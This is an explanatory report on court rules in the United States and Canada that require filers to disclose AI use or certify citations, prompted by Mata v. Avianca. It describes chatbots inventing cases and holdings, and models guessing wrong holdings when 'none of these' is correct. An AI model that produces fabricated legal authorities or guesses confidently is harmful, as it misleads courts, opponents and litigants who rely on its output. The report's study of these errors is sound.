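# Do court rules on disclosing and certifying AI use make filings more reliable?

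## Fabricated citations and the duties courts already imposed

Lawyers argue from earlier decisions, so court filings rely on citations, which give a case's name and the volume and page where a reader can find it. Generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, can draft a filing in minutes, but it can also cite cases that do not exist. In March 2023 two New York lawyers cited several such cases to a federal judge in *Mata v. Avianca*. Their filing prompted courts to write rules about AI. Since then courts in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa have told lawyers and litigants to declare that they used AI, to certify that somebody checked the citations, or both.

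Reliability here means the share of filings whose authorities exist and say what the filer claims. A filing can fall short through a fabricated citation, which refers to a case, statute or other authority that does not exist, or through a misdescribed authority, a real source to which the filer attaches a false quotation or a proposition it does not contain. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 933 matters involving misdescribed authorities among the 2,203 on one public tracker of court cases involving AI errors.

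Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, use real filings to divide the errors into finer categories. A citation may match no case, or join one case's name to another's volume and page. It may also point to the wrong page of the right case, misquote it, or misstate its holding. Anyone with a good database can catch a missing case in a minute or so, but catching a misstated holding requires knowing what the case decided. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) sets a stricter test, which also requires the authority to support the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date.

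### How a chatbot comes to invent a case

A language model learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show why that process produces plausible falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's mathematical analysis predicts that a freshly trained model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

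Citations to obscure cases follow a regular form (party, party, volume, reporter, page, court, year), which a model learns easily. The details that fill in the form are close to arbitrary, like a person's birthday. Nothing about a dispute over an airline's bankruptcy implies that the decision starts on page 1339 of volume 925.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that sometimes abstains. Demir measured this guessing in law, using passages from US opinions in which a court cites a case and states its holding. The model had to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir removed the right holding and made "none of these" the correct answer. Six generative models still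 picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. All six ran with little or no extended reasoning and most were inexpensive, so the results represent inexpensive tools better than the best ones.

The wording of the request also matters, because someone who asks for cases supporting a conclusion may be asking for something that does not exist. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that self-represented litigants are more exposed to this problem because they often start from a popular misconception about the law, and the chatbot builds on it. That is a conjecture about users, but there is some support for the mechanism. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) found high error rates on lawyer-written questions that contained a false premise.

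### How often the tools err

Published error rates range from zero to nearly 90%, mostly because they cover different tools, tasks and years. The highest come from a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about federal cases and found errors in 58% of GPT-4's answers and 88% of Llama 2's.

Legal publishers responded to fabricated citations with retrieval software, which searches a database of real law and then writes from what it finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal database Westlaw, and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That range describes 2024 products, though people still quote it as current. It also includes answers that cite real sources that don't support them, so it is not the rate at which the tools invented cases.

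More recently, Liu and colleagues put the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 case citations. Each model had been the free default in its day, so the test is a fair guide to what an ordinary user would have received. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations, while the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These are minimum figures because the count included only missing cases and mismatched names. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and those cases were less famous.

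*Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a Stanford study (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026), found that commercial tools did badly on a narrower task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI's answered 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Some answers marked wrong may have been correct, because the team found many omissions in the answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, and corrected only its own system's score. The study measured wrong answers about real statutes, so it provides little evidence about invented ones.

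Das and colleagues tested eight experimental retrieval systems on European law. The best made at least one unsupported claim in 8% of its answers on a national civil code and in 20% on the EU's data protection regulation. The worst did so in nearly half. On US research, Claude Opus 5 ranked first in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August. It met every requirement on 55.29% of tasks and scored 90.58% with partial credit. A typical answer is therefore mostly right, with something missing or wrong. These results should be compared with human research. An earlier Vals study, described in LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), found AI tools at least as accurate as lawyers. It covered 200 questions, and none of the market leaders took part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*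 noted.

The newest models invent far fewer citations than earlier ones. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) had 33 models answer questions of Thai law from memory in autumn 2026 and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The weakest open model invented 53%. The Thai result does not transfer directly to American case law, which is larger and less orderly than a statute book, and the newest model in Liu and colleagues' test of case citations is GPT-5.1. But it does show that the risk of fabrication now depends mostly on the choice of tool.

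Reliability should be judged by the whole filing, so even a low rate of invention per citation does real damage. If a tool invents each citation with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody checks, a filing with *n* citations contains no inventions with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For filings with 20 citations, about 22% would contain at least one invented case at GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%, and about 74% would at GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57%. In practice, inventions probably cluster in difficult filings, which would lower both shares.

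### From the prompt to the judge's desk

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practised in state courts and was not admitted to this federal one, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz continued to write them. Judge Castel's findings in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) give an almost day-by-day account of the false citations.

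Schwartz's firm subscribed to a research service with limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine", and asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. The reply contained no case law, so he asked for some with prompts such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT generated several, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of a federal appeals court.

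Looking up the citations would have been the easiest way for Schwartz to catch the fabrications. He had only excerpts of the decisions, and he knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the full text. At some point he looked for *Varghese*, could not find it, and assumed that the case was unpublished or hard to obtain. It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.

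The draft went to LoDuca, whose signature should have meant another check. He read it for style and grammar but opened none of the cases. When he filed it on March 1, the most famous filing with fabricated citations already carried his declaration, under penalty of perjury, that its contents were true and correct.

Avianca's lawyers checked the citations, which the filers had not done. In their reply of March 15, they said they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. The judge's own search also failed, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts of the supposed decisions attached. The text of *Varghese* alone should have been enough to show that the case was fake, because it starts as a widow's wrongful-death claim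 and turns into a different man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that no such case existed. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after the court issued an order to show cause why it should not punish LoDuca.

Each missed check left the work to someone less well placed to do it. Liu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which opponents, law clerks and judges have to verify what filers do not. Fake opinions can also get into the databases that everyone relies on for checking. Castel attached the fake opinion to his own as a warning, and according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis initially included the fake opinion's full text, with working links, then removed it a few days later.

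Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He observed that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up in March. The case drew worldwide publicity, which the programmer Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalled hoping would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake.

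### Rule 11 and the duty not to mislead the court

Castel did not need an AI rule to punish anyone. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already attaches a certificate to every filing in a US federal civil case. Under its present text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an attorney or unrepresented party who presents a paper certifies, among other things, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The older version at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991) was blunter, providing that a signature "constitutes a certificate" that the signer had read the paper and made reasonable inquiry.

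The rule does not list the steps that make an inquiry reasonable. In *Mata*, Castel held that a fake opinion is not existing law and that signing without any inquiry was bad faith, whereas sloppy research would have been merely unreasonable. The duty also continues after filing. Since 1993 it has covered "later advocating" a paper, so a lawyer who stands by a citation after learning that nobody can find it breaks the rule again.

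Penalties may be no harsher than deterrence requires. A judge can strike the paper, reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine or refer the matter to a disciplinary body. The judge can also award the opponent's legal fees if the opponent asks for them. A law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

The procedure that leads to a penalty matters more for AI rules than the list does. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the filer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, after which the judge need only find the conduct objectively unreasonable. If the judge acts without a request, the federal appeals court for New York requires subjective bad faith, which is harder to prove. Castel found bad faith in the false statements and in conscious avoidance, which means deliberately not learning a fact that one strongly suspects. He also noted that any earlier warning to the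 lawyer counts towards bad faith.

Apart from Rule 11, common-law judges have long required advocates not to mislead the court, and professional codes now spell out that duty. New York's code forbids a lawyer to "knowingly make a false statement of fact or law" to a tribunal or to leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who honestly believes an invented case is real does not break this rule by citing it, but must correct the citation once an opponent reports that the case cannot be found. The code for barristers in England and Wales also forbids misleading the court recklessly. These codes bind only lawyers, whereas Rule 11 expressly covers self-represented litigants too.

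### Five kinds of rule

The new instruments add to these duties in five ways, and many courts combine two or more.

| Kind of rule | What the filer must do | How it should improve filings |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing new; the court points out that AI invents authorities and that existing duties apply | Reminds the filer |
| Disclosure rule | State that AI helped with the filing, and sometimes which tool and where | Alerts the opponent and the judge |
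| AI-specific certification | If AI helped, sign that a person checked its output | Reminds the filer at the moment of signing; makes a false statement easier to punish |
| General citation certificate | Sign, with or without AI, that every cited authority exists or is accurate | Does the same for every filing, whatever its source |
| Prohibition | Keep AI out of the filing, or out of parts of it | Removes the source of the error; makes the use itself punishable |

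A warning helps lawyers who do not know that a chatbot can make up cases. Schwartz testified that he did not know this, and a warning would have told him. Warnings should become less useful as more lawyers learn it, although a judge who later has to decide whether a lawyer acted in bad faith could still use one as proof of notice.

Disclosing AI use can prompt a judge or opponent to check a filing more closely. This helps only if filers answer honestly and if disclosures are rare enough to distinguish some filings from the rest. In *Mata*, disclosure would have saved little time, since Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks without it.

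Certification is meant to prevent carelessness. The National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025) traces AI-specific certification to one of the earliest orders, in which Judge Brantley Starr in Texas required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that they had verified its output. But filers may not know they have used AI. Research databases now have it built in, and someone who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine, as Schwartz did, may certify in good faith that no AI was involved. A certificate covering all citations avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the filer used AI. UNC Law Library reports that Florida's Supreme Court adopted one in May 2026, requiring verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", and Demir describes a similar proposal in Texas.

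Prohibition is the bluntest of the five. The National Law Review gives the example of Judge Sharon Coleman of Illinois, whose rules bar parties from using AI to draft memoranda or to support legal authority. A court can enforce a ban only if it detects the AI use, and a careful draft may show no sign of it, so in practice the ban is enforced mainly against people whose citations have already proved faulty.

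The National Law Review's commentary dismisses both disclosure and certification orders as redundant because Rule 11 already applies to fake citations, whoever or whatever produced them. It concludes that the orders "change paperwork, not practice". This is correct about the duty but less convincing about proof. Under Rule 11, a judge must reconstruct what inquiry the filer made and, in some courts, what the filer was thinking. A signed statement that a named person looked up every citation is an assertion of fact, and a missing case is strong evidence that it was false, which makes punishment easier. The statement may not make anyone open the cases before signing, and LoDuca's declaration under penalty of perjury is a discouraging precedent.

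## United States: orders by single judges and the move to citation certificates

American rules on AI in court filings began with individual judges. A federal trial judge can issue a standing order, which applies to every case before that judge, without colleagues' agreement. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued his in May 2023, while the lawyers in *Mata* were still explaining their conduct to Judge Castel. Everyone appearing before Starr had to attest either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted. He would strike the filings of anyone who did not attest to one or the other.

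### What individual judges ask filers to sign

Other judges adopted the same formula. Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed the orders for the *Drug and Device Law* blog, quotes a version from Judge Olvera in the Southern District of Texas. Parties before him promise at the start of a case that a person will check any AI-drafted language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Naming the sources is useful because it rules out asking the chatbot whether a case it cited is real. One weakness is that the parties sign before they write their briefs. If a judge later finds a fake case, the party has broken a promise, which is harder to punish than a false statement about a finished document.

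Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, also of the Northern District of Texas, gives two reasons for his own certificate: chatbots invent quotations and citations, and they may be biased. Lawyers swear an oath to set their prejudices aside, he writes, but the people who program the software do not. Better software would fix the invented citations but could never answer the objection about the oath. A party who thinks a platform is accurate enough for legal briefing may still ask his permission to use it and explain why.

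In June 2023 Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago instead required parties who used generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose that and identify the tool. Judges can change or withdraw a standing order as easily as they issue one, so a filer should read the version on the judge's web page shortly before filing.

Judge Vernon Broderick of the Southern District of New York requires both disclosure and certification under a rule that took effect on October 29, 2025. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, which tracks AI orders, a party who uses generative AI in the "preparation" of a document must disclose that. A party who uses it in the "drafting" must also certify that they independently reviewed and verified the AI-drafted portions and complied with Rule 11. Broderick provides a sample certificate, and he may strike a filing that lacks the required certificate or impose other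 sanctions.

Ropes & Gray reads the rule as requiring no certificate when a party used AI only for research, and thinks the wording could mean that research needs no disclosure either. On this reading, a lawyer who asks a chatbot for supporting cases and then writes the brief without AI would not have to sign a certificate. The brief would still carry the risk that worries the judge, since the fake cases in *Mata* came from AI research.

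Magistrate Judge Arlene Lindsay, in the neighbouring Eastern District, instead asks for disclosure of any "AI" used in preparation, but for a certificate only where "generative AI" drafted the text. Taken literally, the disclosure requirement covers ordinary software. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order search results for decades, so lawyers may use AI without knowing it, or without knowing whether to disclose it.

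Judge Nina Wang of Colorado avoids these distinctions by requiring a certificate with every filing. Under her order, the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, the certificate must state "the use, or non-use" of generative AI, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign it. It doesn't count towards the page limit. If they used AI for any drafting, each must certify that the filer or another person reviewed all AI-drafted language for accuracy, including passages later edited, and that every citation refers to a real authority. In *Mata*, both Schwartz and LoDuca would have had to sign. In a large firm, a routine motion could require half a dozen signatures.

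Some judges also want to know how the filer checked. Judge John Cronan, in Manhattan, requires a certificate "describing in detail the steps taken to verify" the authorities and facts that an AI tool generated. A filer who took no steps would have to invent them, which is a more deliberate lie than signing a stock sentence. For that reason, Cronan's certificate is probably the best of the AI-specific ones, although it takes the longest to write.

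Two magistrate judges in the Northern District of California regulate AI use without requiring a certificate. Judge Kang requires parties to identify the AI tools that drafted their text, either in the document itself or in a separate notice, and to keep a record of which passages came from AI in case he asks. They must also keep their prompts so they can show that they did not give a chatbot material covered by a protective order. Judge van Keulen treats the ordinary signature on a filing as confirmation that counsel personally checked any AI output.

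A court can also require a certificate only from someone who has already caused problems. According to Ropes & Gray, a New York bankruptcy judge in *Stern v. Molina* (2025) imposed no fine over fake cases, but ordered a party to swear with every later filing that they had verified each authority, and to keep copies of all the authorities until the proceedings closed. An order like this places no burden on careful filers, but it can't prevent a first offence.

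### Bans and their exceptions

Judge Coleman of Illinois limits her ban to memoranda and supporting authority, but Judge Newman of the Southern District of Ohio and Judge Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio forbid AI in preparing any filing. The penalties Newman lists range from striking the pleading to contempt and dismissal of the lawsuit. The federal court for the Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate with every filing stating that nobody used AI for the research behind it and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation.

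Most of these bans have exceptions for products that now include generative AI. Newman exempts information from legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office programs, so a lawyer in Ohio could draft a brief with the assistant built into Microsoft Word and plausibly argue that the exception applied. North Carolina exempts AI embedded in traditional legal research tools, which would allow the kind of legal database assistant whose errors Magesh and colleagues measured. The part of the North Carolina certificate saying that a person checked every citation is what protects the court, and it would work just as well without the ban.

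### Rules for a whole court

Some courts have replaced or supplemented individual judges' orders with a court-wide rule. The federal court in Hawaii adopted one in November 2023. It requires filers who rely on unverified AI output to disclose this in a declaration and confirm that none of the material is fictitious. Nebraska's federal court now requires the certificate that accompanies a brief to state either that no generative AI helped draft the brief or that a human signatory verified everything the AI produced.

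The Northern District of Texas, where Starr and Kacsmaryk sit, now has a disclosure rule. A party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The presiding judge may direct the party to identify which parts AI helped to prepare.

The neighbouring Eastern District revised its own AI rule, effective December 2025. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* quotes the court as citing "an increasing number of filings" in which filers had failed to verify what the software produced. The court acknowledged that Rule 11 and the ethics rules already applied to these filers, but argued for a new rule because they were not obeying the existing ones.

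State courts have also devised their own requirements. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires filers to state on the first page that the document contains AI-generated material and to certify that they checked it using print reporters, traditional databases or other reliable means. UNC Law Library describes an order from Gray County, Texas, requiring a person licensed to practise law in Texas to do the check. A self-represented litigant could hardly comply without hiring a lawyer.

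The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a person responsible for a document to verify any part that AI produced or modified, but it does not require disclosure. The penalties include waiver, which means the court treats the affected issue as abandoned. That is severe in a criminal appeal, because a defendant could lose a good argument through a lawyer's carelessness.

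The number of federal judges who now have AI orders is hard to establish because judges post them on their own pages, and the trackers that UNC Law Library lists, from Law360, Lexis and Responsible AI in Legal Services, differ in scope. A total would also depend on whether it included warnings, district-wide rules and orders made in a single case. Federal judges were still issuing new orders in 2025, and Law360 Pulse's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* reviews them.

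The variety of the rules matters more than their number to the people who have to follow them. A lawyer with one case before each of Broderick, Cronan and Lindsay must meet three sets of requirements within one metropolitan area. Many firms have responded by putting an AI certification in every relevant document they file in any court, according to *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*, a blog post from Esquire Solutions, which sells services to litigators. This is a sensible way to avoid a penalty, but it means the disclosure no longer helps a judge decide which filings deserve a closer look.

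Yeary advises lawyers to read their opponents' certificates carefully, because a doubtful one can support a motion for sanctions under Rule 11. This incentive may lead lawyers to check citations that a busy judge would not, but it also encourages arguments about paperwork when the citations are fine.

### Courts that decided against asking

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, nearly became the first appeals court with an AI rule. Lawyers there already certify that their briefs meet the court's typeface and length requirements. LawNext's *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers* (2023) reported that the court proposed in November 2023 to add a sentence about AI to that certificate. Filers would have certified either that they used no generative AI program in drafting or that a human had reviewed all generated text,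 "including all citations and legal analysis", for accuracy and approved it. Under the proposal's penalty clause, published by the legal news site Texas Lawbook, the court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation.

The court took comments until January 4, 2024. Many lawyers wrote that the rule was unnecessary because they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Gary Sasso of the law firm Carlton Fields objected instead that the rule allowed too much. In an email among the comments published by Courthouse News (2024), he called it "almost worse than no policy at all", because a firm could comply by having ChatGPT write the whole brief and a first-year associate check that the authorities existed and said what the brief reported. If the associate checked properly, the brief would be reliable, and more so than many that lawyers write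 themselves, though plenty of people would share Sasso's distaste for producing it this way.

In June 2024 the court announced that it would not adopt the rule. According to the National Law Review, its reason was that blaming AI does not excuse conduct that existing appellate rules already punish. That reason doesn't address the practical argument for a certificate, which is that it might prompt filers to check their work or make a violation easier to prove.

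The Fifth Circuit returned to the episode in a later opinion, where it mistakenly dated the subcommittee that wrote the proposal to spring 2024, some months after the proposal was public. The court also noted that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than cases that don't exist. The abandoned proposal would have covered those errors because it extended to legal analysis, but some certificates other courts have since adopted are narrower.

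Under the Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, lawyers and litigants may use AI within legal and ethical limits, and courts should not require them to disclose it in a pleading. Trial courts still issue their own orders. Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* prohibits filers from submitting AI-generated citations, summaries or holdings that are fabricated or that they have not verified. It also requires disclosure and the judge's approval when someone uses AI to generate or alter evidence.

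The order defines AI as any technology that simulates human intelligence, including machines that generate "text, recommendations, predictions, or decisions". A disclosure rule with that definition would be unworkable because it would cover predictive typing. The broad definition does little harm here because the order forbids only unverified citations. The state policy has no force in federal court, so a Chicago lawyer can have no duty to disclose AI use in state court but still face Coleman's ban in federal court.

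New York's state courts have left much of the regulation of AI in filings to individual judges. The court system's interim policy of October 2025 requires training for judges and staff, restricts them to approved tools and keeps AI out of judicial decisions. It does not cover filers, who have to check each judge's rules. Justice Peter Weinmann in Erie County requires disclosure and a certificate that a person reviewed and verified the filing. In a 2025 decision that Ropes & Gray summarise, Justice Nancy Bannon in Manhattan described using AI in connection with filings as a "sanctionable infraction", although she could not confirm that anyone in the case had done so. The disclosure that Justice Weinmann requires would therefore be an admission of sanctionable conduct before Justice Bannon.

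### Florida replaces disclosure with a citation certificate

Local disclosure rules lasted about five months in Florida before the state's Supreme Court replaced them. On January 15, 2026, the trial court for Miami-Dade County, which has around 80 judges, ordered anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing to disclose that use on the face of the document. Filers also had to certify that they had independently reviewed and verified "all factual assertions, legal authority, and citations". Chief Judge Ariana Fajardo Orshan wrote that the court should not have to check citations to find out whether cases exist.

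Broward County followed on January 26 with a differently worded certificate. It covered every citation to the law or the record, as well as any quotations, paraphrases, facts and legal analysis that AI had drafted. Esquire Solutions reports that all pleadings had to include it. But the certificate opens with a statement that the filer used generative AI, so only filers who had used it could sign truthfully. Both courts could fine violators or refer them to the Florida Bar for discipline.

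On May 28 the Florida Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515, which governs signatures on filings throughout the state. As of June 15, everyone who signs a filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that it wanted a "statewide, uniform replacement" for local orders on disclosure and certification. The opinion discusses hallucinated authorities at some length, but the duty applies whether or not anyone used AI.

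A citation certificate spares filers the questions that make the New York rules awkward, such as whether research counts as preparation or whether a database's search function is generative. It should also stay relevant longer. Lawyers told Law360 Pulse that they expected AI tools to be nearly free of hallucinations within six to 18 months, and if they are right, a rule written around hallucinations will soon look dated. Shawn Helms, a technology lawyer at McDermott Will & Emery, thought people would eventually stop checking such tools properly and that this would be fine 99.9% of the time. A citation certificate would still apply to the other 0.1% and to errors people make without AI.

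In exchange, Florida gave up disclosure, so judges and opponents no longer learn from the filing that AI helped write it. The new wording is also narrower than Broward's. Citing a nonexistent case or giving a wrong volume number plainly violates it. It is less clear whether a lawyer who gives a case's name and page correctly but misstates what it decided has failed to cite it "accurately". Misdescribed authorities are common in Demir's count, so this doubt affects a large share of known errors. A drafter who borrows the Florida text should add that each authority supports the proposition the filer cites it for.

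Filers in Florida also make the representation simply by signing, which they already had to do. Someone who has never read Rule 2.515 makes it without noticing, much as lawyers make the Rule 11 certification every day. The Miami-Dade and Broward rules at least required AI users to write out their representation in the filing.

The amendment gives courts clear power to punish a signer whose filing contradicts the representation. After notice and a chance to be heard, the court can reprimand the signer, hold them in contempt, or order them to pay costs or the other side's legal fees. It can also strike the document or dismiss the proceedings. Florida judges already had many of these powers, but the state Supreme Court wanted to remove any doubt that they could use them for inaccurate filings involving AI.

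In June, Connecticut's state judges adopted a rule that still applies only when a filer uses AI. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, lawyers and self-represented litigants must independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. A violation can end the case. The duty is broader than Florida's in one respect because it covers evidence, and a fabricated exhibit can mislead a court as badly as a fabricated precedent. Filers who did not use AI, or did not realise they had, have no new duty.

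### The Tenth Circuit's rule for 2027

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming, has now done what the Fifth Circuit decided against. It had been dealing with fake citations for some time. Its Bankruptcy Appellate Panel had already found, in the general order *In re Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), that chatbots lacked "the necessary guarantees of accuracy and reliability" for legal writing.

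The Tenth Circuit's December 2025 decision in *Moore v. City of Del City* shows how much work one such brief can cause. The judges ordered Moore to supply accurate copies of eleven cases or explain how nonexistent ones had got into her brief. They also wanted her to explain why she had attributed propositions wrongly to two other cases, and to list her AI tools, prompts and outputs. Moore missed the October 31 deadline and answered on November 17 without explaining the delay. The court had to rely on its inherent power and the appellate rule on frivolous appeals to threaten sanctions, because Rule 11 applies only in the trial courts.

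The court published a draft rule in September 2026. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, said that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept receiving AI-generated material that nobody had checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting. The Fifth Circuit's critics, however, had concluded that a new rule was pointless because lawyers already had this duty.

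The proposal met little resistance this time. The comment period ran to October 18, and Wolpert said only a few comments arrived. The court approved the rule on November 20, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian report that also draws on Reuters, has the fullest list of the rule's contents. The rule still permits AI, but lawyers and self-represented litigants must confirm that a human checked the document before filing. The check covers whether every cited authority exists, whether quotations and citations are accurate, and whether the decisions support the arguments.

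Florida's wording omits the last item, whether the decisions support the arguments, which takes by far the most work to check. A paralegal can confirm in a morning that 20 cases exist, but confirming that each one supports the sentence it follows means reading and understanding the relevant parts of all 20. Every court's rules already called for this, and a filer who signs this certificate will find it hard to claim otherwise.

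Accounts of the rule differ on whether it covers every filing or only those prepared with AI. According to InternetUA, the September draft applied where the filer had used AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, writes that the rule requires human review of "all court filings that use artificial intelligence", but then describes a certificate of "all cited authorities and quotations" without that limit. РАПСИ also starts with AI-prepared documents, then lists duties that do not mention AI. Some of these, such as having no improper purpose and stating facts that the record supports, are ordinary obligations that would make little sense if they applied only to AI users. This suggests that the certificate covers every filing, though the evidence is thin. Until the court or its clerk says otherwise, the safe course is to include the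 certificate in every brief from January 1, including those prepared without AI.

The penalties are heavy and can fall on the lawyer, the client or both. The court may treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or affirm the decision below. It may also impose a fine, make the violator pay the opponent's costs and legal fees, or begin disciplinary proceedings that could bar the lawyer from practising before it. As in Oklahoma, a client can lose because of something the lawyer failed to do. Clients therefore have a reason to ask who checked the citations, but most will never hear of the rule.

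### No national rule yet

Federal trial courts follow one set of procedural rules, so a change to Rule 11 could replace dozens of local orders at once. The current round of amendments includes no such change. Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55 among the proposals, but not Rule 11. Amendments normally take more than two years from publication to effect, so a proposal published in August 2027 would be unlikely to apply before December 2029, and the software will have changed several times by then.

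States can act faster, and they may not all follow Florida. Texas has a proposal for a similar citation certificate, but Chief Justice Jimmy Blacklock has said his court will discuss a complete ban on AI in legal proceedings, according to UNC Law Library. For now, a filer has to check the judge's own page, then the local rules, then any statewide rule. The table lists the main American models, including two that are no longer active.

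| Court | Trigger | What the filer signs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, N.D. Texas (May 2023) | Appearing in a case | AI will draft nothing, or a person will check what it drafts | Striking of filings |
| Judge Broderick, S.D. New York | AI used in preparation; more if used in drafting | Disclosure; for drafting, also a certificate of independent review | Striking, sanctions or other remedies |
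| Judge Wang, Colorado | Every filing | Use or non-use of AI, signed by all drafters; if used, that a person checked the text and the cases are real | Existing sanctions, including Rule 11 |
| Northern District of Texas | AI used to prepare a brief | Disclosure on the first page; details if the judge asks | Existing sanctions, including Rule 11 |
| Western District of North Carolina | Every filing | No AI in research, apart from traditional legal tools; a lawyer or paralegal checked every citation | Existing sanctions, including Rule 11 |
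| Judge Newman, S.D. Ohio | Any AI use outside the exceptions | Nothing extra; the use itself is forbidden | Striking, fines, contempt or dismissal |
| Fifth Circuit (proposed 2023, dropped 2024) | Every filing with a certificate of compliance | No AI in drafting, or a human reviewed all generated text | Striking and sanctions on the signer |
| Miami-Dade County (January 2026, since replaced) | AI used in preparation | Disclosure; facts, authorities and citations independently verified | Fines and referral to the Florida Bar |
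| Florida, Rule 2.515 (from June 15, 2026) | Every filing | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Reprimand, contempt, costs, fees, striking or dismissal |
| Connecticut (June 2026) | AI-produced citations, authorities or evidence | A duty to verify them independently | Sanctions that can end the case |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | AI used in drafting | A duty to have a responsible person verify the AI portions | Sanctions, including waiver of the issue |
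| Tenth Circuit (from January 1, 2027) | Probably every filing; accounts differ | A human checked that authorities exist, are accurately quoted and support the arguments | Waiver, striking, dismissal or affirmance, fines, fees or discipline |

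## Canada: declarations of AI use and certificates of authenticity

In Canada, courts rather than individual judges wrote the main rules on AI in filings. Most are practice directions, which are procedural instructions for everyone who appears before a court. Manitoba's Court of King's Bench issued the first on June 23, 2023, the day after Judge Castel fined the lawyers in *Mata*. The one-paragraph direction required parties who had used AI to prepare a submission to say how they had used it.

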